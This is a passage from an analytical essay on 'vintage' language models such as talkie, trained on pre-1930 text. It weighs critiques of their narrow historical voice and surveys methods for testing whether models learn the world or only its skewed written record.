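The first two columns show that old text helps when everything else is equal, although some of talkie's lead comes from recognising the style. The last two show that a much larger model can write more like the period than talkie does, even though it was also trained on later text. Memorisation probably doesn't explain this. The researchers avoided famous books, and four other models asked to fill in obscure names from 16 of the texts got none right in 240 attempts.

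But modern models exaggerate period features, putting "thee" and "thou" into novels where they don't belong and making female characters too pious. A model could learn this from later writing about the nineteenth century, which focuses on what has changed since then, much as writers mention a banana's colour when it is green.

### Whose 1930?

Most people alive in 1930 never published anything. Polay, Farr and Jack, doctoral students in history and computer science, argue in *The Archive is Not a Toy* that talkie therefore "speaks confidently for the past in the voice of its narrowest slice". They object that its builders used whatever English print was easy to obtain, most of it probably by white men from the elite, and have not released the training data. Farr met two of the builders five months before the release and asked how they would choose texts and acknowledge gaps. She reports that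 they showed only vague interest and considered these questions outside the scope of their work.

When a user asked talkie whether it would let a black professor teach its child, it answered no and recommended segregation. Polay and colleagues worry that a casual user will take such an answer as the view of people in 1930. It presumably doesn't reflect what black parents thought at the time.

The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, is more enthusiastic, but his experiments support part of this criticism. For Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, he asked 70 copies of talkie for their profession, age and home. The answers overwhelmingly described men, surprisingly often in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. He also asked 100 copies what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One copy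 named Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the president.

The training text only partly explains these answers. Breen points out that the etiquette manuals, one of which dates from 1859, made the chat version sound more Victorian. A few books that the builders chose for their format may therefore have shaped its voice more than millions of pages of newspapers did. Like the image generators that draw clocks at 10:10 unless told otherwise, talkie can do more than its default suggests. It wrote a more modern poem when Breen gave it a more modern prompt.

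Levine and colleagues acknowledge the leaks, the modern influence on the chat version and the risk of offensive answers. They plan to add other languages and believe they can collect well over a trillion tokens. The additional text should make the model more capable, but more print from the same libraries won't add people who were never in print. In their April 2026 announcement, they said they hoped to release a model on the level of GPT-3 that summer, but no successor seems to have appeared.

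Supporters of vintage models don't want them to replace historical sources. Breen thinks "chatting with Lincoln" produces historical fiction. He would rather use the models to explore what people in a period took for granted, or to simulate ordinary people from sources such as court testimony, parish records and lists of what people owned when they died. Göttlich and colleagues argue that hindsight is hard to escape without vintage models. A historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 can't forget the war that followed, and a modern model's training data includes texts written after it. They also pass on a workshop participant's warning that vintage models inherit inequalities in which documents survived and which were digitised.

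Much of the disagreement is about what kind of claim a model's answer can support. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (Poibeau, 2026) separates claims about texts, public discourse and whole populations. talkie's answer about the professor is good evidence that people printed such opinions but poor evidence of how many people held them.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people interact with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and guess its moral judgments. Those who used talkie became less inclined to believe that people were more moral in the past. The experiment measured a change in the beliefs of people living now, and the researchers say that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people believed in 1930.

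### Surprise at later events

Polay and colleagues also write that models "cannot represent perspectives or facts outside of the dataset". Events after the cutoff can test this claim. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising they were to the model. The score, in bits per byte, is the training penalty summed over the text and divided by the text's length (a byte is about one letter in English).

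Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in other vintage models.

This score is an imperfect measure of foresight. A model that could predict an event should give its description a lower score, but the score also depends on how familiar the words are. Kocur's largest model averaged 0.89 bits per byte on vocabulary from before 1919 and 3.95 on later vocabulary. The Polish for "second world war" scored only 0.73, because each word in it was ordinary in 1900, while NKWD, the initials of the Soviet secret police, scored 8.17. These scores don't show that the model predicted the war or ruled out the secret police. A better test would compare each real event with a false one described in equally familiar words.

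When people ask these models directly about the future, the answers stay close to the past. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. Kocur's model dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It also dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, which it described as a union of dynasties. A model of classical Chinese described in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials setting manufacturing quotas. These models gave fluent answers based on the closest match in their training texts, much as GPT-3.5 mistook Ankara for the more famous Istanbul.

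### Ideas the period had not written down

Programming gives a more favourable test, because a model can learn the rules from examples in its prompt. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few programs in Python, a language that dates from the 1990s, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, and larger models did slightly better. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For example, given a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

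Nobody had written that program by 1930, so talkie did behave correctly in a case outside its record. But it did so by applying an old idea to new information. The prompt supplied the programming language, and people in 1930 already knew that subtraction undoes addition and that reversing a cipher decodes it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the much harder test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) names the project Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt at this kind of test. Its developer, Michael Hla, also built GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters. According to its description, one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was trained with reinforcement learning to explain why nineteenth-century physics can't account for observations such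 as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It scored 0.58 on the project's physics test, and a later version did better.

This isn't yet evidence of independent discovery. Somebody who knew the later physics chose the observations and presumably decided which explanations to reward, so the training may have pointed towards the answers. The original training text may also have contained some of the answers. The standard GPT-1900 model, which the first version appears to use, includes some data from after 1900, according to the description of another version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

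No vintage model has clearly inferred a substantial fact about the world that people in its period had not written down. This is weak evidence that none could, because these models are small by current standards and learned from badly damaged text. Researchers have also tested them mainly on later events. Nobody seems to have checked whether talkie can work out how people who never appeared in print were living in 1930, even though that year's United States census could be used to check its answers.

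## How to test a world-model claim against a skewed record

The 1930 census asked households whether they owned a radio. If talkie gave the right share of homes with radios, it might have inferred the figure from how people wrote about radios, or learned it from a manufacturer's advertisement. When the record and the world agree, as they do about most things, a correct answer can't show which of them a model has learned.

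A useful test needs cases where the world and the record differ. It also needs an independent measurement of what is true in those cases, and a measure of the training text that shows what a model would answer if it only copied that text. Researchers had all of this for the compression and distinction tests on games and street maps because they had made the record themselves. The benchmark built on American surveys had good independent measurements but no count of what the models' training text contained. The colour tests came closer, since they compared models with both human judgments and counts of text.

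### Separating two kinds of agreement

Liu and colleagues published enough numbers about colour for a rough calculation. Their text counts correlated at 0.44 with people's judgments, so a model could agree with people to some extent just by copying the text. A partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains once we allow for this. Write $r_{MP}$ for the correlation between the model and people, $r_{MT}$ for the one between the model and the text counts, and $r_{TP}$ for the one between the text counts and people. The model's agreement with people, with text held fixed, is

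$$r_{MP\cdot T}=\frac{r_{MP}-r_{MT}\,r_{TP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MT}^2)(1-r_{TP}^2)}}$$

The product $r_{MT}\,r_{TP}$ is the agreement we would expect if the model resembled people only because both resemble the text. With five examples in the prompt, the smallest PaLM model correlated at 0.53 with people and 0.62 with the text counts. Using the figures to three decimal places gives

$$\frac{0.526-0.620\times 0.442}{\sqrt{(1-0.620^2)(1-0.442^2)}}\approx 0.36$$

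Swapping people and text in the formula gives the model's agreement with the text, with people held fixed. If people and text agreed perfectly, the denominator would be zero and the result undefined, so the formula also requires that the record and the world differ.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Agreement with people, text held fixed | Agreement with text, people held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
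| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 5 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 5 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 0 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 0 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 5 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 5 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

In every pair, the larger model agrees much more with people in ways that the text counts can't explain. We would expect this if larger models learn more about the colours of things. But even the largest PaLM model still agrees a good deal with the text in ways that people don't. PaLM's agreement with the text falls with size only when the prompt includes examples, and GPT-3's rises slightly with size.

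These figures only illustrate the method. The published correlations are averages of rank correlations, and putting averages into the formula doesn't give the average partial correlation. More seriously, the counts cover only short phrases and don't come from the models' own training text, so holding them fixed removes only part of the record's influence. If PaLM learned a colour from a longer passage, for example, the calculation would count its agreement with people as something the text doesn't explain.

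### Searching the training text

Most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. For one OLMo model, it searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about four and a half seconds. When the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found documents containing those words.

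A search like this can show that an answer was available to copy, but not that the model copied it, and the tool's developers warn against treating the matches as causes. A failed search is also weak evidence that the information was absent, because the text may express it in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code broke up the matches and often hid the true source. One remedy is to index the people and places a text mentions instead of its exact words, as *LMEnt* (2025) does, so that a search for Buffalo, New York can also find passages that call it something else.

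Researchers also need to search the text the model was trained on. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used a searchable collection that only approximates the text behind OLMo 2, and warns that its counts for that model are also approximate. *Olmo 3* released the actual training tokens. Researchers could use them to repeat the colour test and count every mention of a banana's colour, including those in longer passages.

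Exact counts from the training text can correct even the developers' description of a model. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched OLMo 2's training text for statements and minutes from the committee that sets American interest rates. The latest they found dated from November 2022, a year before the official cutoff. They also tried a common shortcut, which guesses whether a model trained on a document from how well the model predicts its text. The scores mostly reflected the document's period and type.

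Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt came close to a full test in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026). They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in Olmo 3's 7.4 trillion training tokens. They asked two of the Olmo 3 models to pick the more popular of each pair, and used Wikipedia page views as an outside measure of popularity. The smaller model's judgments correlated with the training counts at 0.74 and the larger model's at 0.80. Page views correlated with the counts at 0.76.

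The researchers conclude that the models' judgments follow the training text more closely than page views. But they don't report the correlation between the judgments and page views, which is needed both to support that conclusion and to calculate the partial correlation. Given the other two correlations, it could be anything from about 0.20 to almost 1 for the larger model, so that model's judgments might match page views better than its training text. The 1,000 rarest names would be the most informative cases, because their page views correlated at only 0.10 with the training counts. Page views are also not a fully independent measurement, since people look up what they have read about.

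Logic can sometimes replace an outside measurement. If one country borders a second, the second must border the first, however often people write about each, so a difference in how a model answers the two questions can't come from the world. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) used OLMo's training data to study pairs of logically equivalent facts in which one name is much more common than the other. It attributes differences in the models' answers to how often the names appear.

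### Retraining on an altered record

To find out whether part of the record caused an answer, researchers can change that part, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so in *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) started from saved copies of OLMo 2 and repeated only a short stretch of its training. They chose facts the model had learned during that stretch, such as the capital of France, and replaced the documents that mentioned both "Paris" and "France".

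Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, the model no longer learned the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case. So the model had learned partly from documents that mentioned only one of the names, or had already learned something from earlier text.

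They also altered the skew of the record. In documents that mentioned a stereotypically male job, they changed the male pronouns to female ones, and they did the reverse for stereotypically female jobs. The retrained models relied less on stereotypes when working out whether "she" in a sentence meant the developer or the designer. Since only the text had changed, and not the jobs people do, this is good evidence that the models' answers depended on the record.

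If a model still knows a fact after researchers remove the text that states it, the model may have inferred the fact from traces, or the researchers may have missed some of the text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show how easily researchers can miss it. They found passages that a model could complete word for word, then trained a new model without exact copies of them. The new model could still complete about 40% of the passages. Many had survived as near-copies or in overlapping fragments, and others followed an obvious pattern, such as counting. After a stricter clean-up, the figure was about 1%.

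In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) built checks for such problems into their experiment. They trained an English-trained model further on Persian text and asked it 500 multiple-choice questions in Persian. The wrong answers were random in the easy version and plausible in the hard version, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian poet's birthplace.

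| Sentences removed from the Persian text | Share of text removed | Correct, hard version | Correct, easy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Those naming both halves of a fact | 0.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| All those naming its subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Random ones that named neither half | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| (English model with no Persian training) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |

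Removing random sentences did no harm, so the losses in the other rows came from losing the facts, not from having less text. Removing only the sentences that named both halves of a fact left much of the information in place, possibly because a document can name a poet in one sentence and the poet's birthplace in the next. The easy version would have made the models look much better informed than they were. The right baseline is the English model, which scored 26% and 31% without having learned any Persian, rather than the 20% expected from random guessing.

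A model can also rely only a little on the text that states a fact when it answers a question about it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares small models trained with and without the sentences that supported thousands of facts. The researchers removed every sentence that named both halves of a fact, and those that named only one half if that name was fairly rare. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points, from about 20%. The models may have pieced together some answers from the remaining text, but they may also have favoured common answers that happened to be right.

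Grammar offers clearer evidence of learning from traces. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 grammatical patterns, such as the rule that allows "most adults noticed themselves" but not "most adults noticed herself". They set aside the sentences that contained a pattern and estimated which of the remaining sentences most helped the model learn it. Then they deleted the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the text, and trained again. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they deleted random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The drop was larger for all 15 patterns and in all five models tested.

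For a few patterns, such as passives, the researchers had set aside only sentences that used the test's words, so some of the "indirect" sentences did contain the pattern. That can't explain the results for the other patterns. But grammar is a feature of the text, so a model that infers a rule of grammar has still learned about the record. The experiment shows that models can use traces, but it doesn't show that they can use them to correct a skew.

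Retraining can settle causal questions that searching can't, but researchers have to decide how much to remove. A model can still learn a fact from a paraphrase if they remove too little, and removing too much also takes out the traces it might have used to infer the fact. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) went to the second extreme by replacing the names in its training text with placeholders. Although 10% to 13% of mentions remained, the models did little better than guessing on factual questions. Such a model is a useful baseline, but its failure doesn't show that a model couldn't infer facts from ordinary text.

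### Documents scanned after training

Retraining the largest models is too expensive, and most developers don't release what it would require. But anyone can test these models on documents that existed before training and that nobody had scanned. A researcher could ask a model what a village's poor-relief accounts from 1850 are likely to contain, save its answers, and then scan the accounts. Unlike a new event, the contents of the accounts are something the model might in principle have inferred from the record it had.

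Underwood and colleagues think it is too late to create a truly hidden historical test set. They suggest that developers instead agree to leave certain books out of training. Their argument that it is too late is convincing for published books, many of which are already online, but less so for archives. Most of the British Library's newspapers are still missing from the British Newspaper Archive, and most offices never published their accounts.

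No example of the full test stands out. The closest is *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026), which compares famous old works with a new collection of five texts from 1610 to 1689. It warns that a model may predict a famous work well because copies are common online, not because it understands old Italian. But the texts in the new collection may have been scanned earlier, and the study measured how predictable the language was, not what the models could infer about seventeenth-century Italy.

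A document that seems new may have been copied or quoted somewhere. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) makes this point about newly published text and adds that the risk grows as later models train on the test itself. A familiar type of document is also easier to predict. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) found that forecasting models benefited from familiarity with a kind of data even when all the test data was newer than their training data. A model that has seen thousands of parish registers might therefore easily predict the contents of another ordinary one.

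A model can beat chance without knowing the answers, so chance is the wrong standard. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether the American economy had grown by more than 2% a year in that quarter. They scored the answers by how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing would score 0.5. A model trained only on text up to 2011, which could not have known the results, scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024. It had presumably learned habits of answering that happened to suit those years. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore judge modern models by how far they beat models like this one on the same questions.

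For village accounts, a model's predictions could be compared with a historian's guess from the date and county alone. If the model did better, and its training text contained no copy of the accounts, it would have inferred something about that village.

The choice of test documents matters as much as their secrecy. More files from the clerk who ignored people without land would also leave those people out, so the best test documents come from someone who used different criteria for whom to record. Before anyone scanned the Dutch East India Company wills, researchers could have used them to test whether a model trained on their index could predict whom the index had left out.

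### Results that would move each position

One experiment could distinguish the three positions better than any of those above. Researchers could write a large amount of text about an imaginary island where 90% of the goats are white, then delete most mentions of white goats, until 85% of the remaining mentions of a goat's colour are of black goats. They would leave in indirect clues that most goats are white, such as a shepherd who loses sight of his flock in the snow and a visitor who is surprised to see a black goat. They would then train models of several sizes on the remaining text and ask each one what share of the island's goats are white.

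If the answers stayed near 15% at every model size, however the researchers worded the question, that would be strong evidence that models learn only the record and against the view that larger models come to represent the world behind it. If the answers rose towards 90% as the models grew, without any hint that the text was skewed, people who hold that models learn only the record would have to abandon or weaken that view. If they replied that the shepherd and the snow are part of the record too, they would be accepting the third position, that a model can work out from the record something that its colour mentions get wrong.

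The results would support the third position most strongly if the answers rose only when the clues were present, or only after the researchers told the models how the island's writers chose what to mention. They would weaken it if neither made a difference. The researchers should also train some models on text without the clues. If those models still answered 90%, they would probably be relying on what they had learned about goats elsewhere, and the experiment would need a less familiar animal.

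A result from an invented island might not carry over to real text, where the clues are less tidy and nobody knows the deletion rate. Researchers could check this by finding facts that surveys have measured and that OLMo's training text misrepresents, then seeing whether larger models' answers move towards the survey results or the text. The survey results would have to be missing from the training text.

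### Where no trace survives

All these tests need evidence that the model didn't have, and sometimes there is none. Suppose two models agree on everything anyone can check about Saint-Domingue but give different accounts of what a woman who escaped in 1780 told her children. If nobody wrote down what she said and no descendant remembers it, every document and every future excavation may be equally probable under both accounts. One account could be correct, and the model that gave it could even have reasoned well, but we would have no way to test which one it was.

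Scores on surviving documents wouldn't settle the matter, because the lost ones may have been different. A newly discovered court record could one day make the woman's story testable. Until then, a model can justify at most a range of possibilities, and nobody can check whether that range is right for her.
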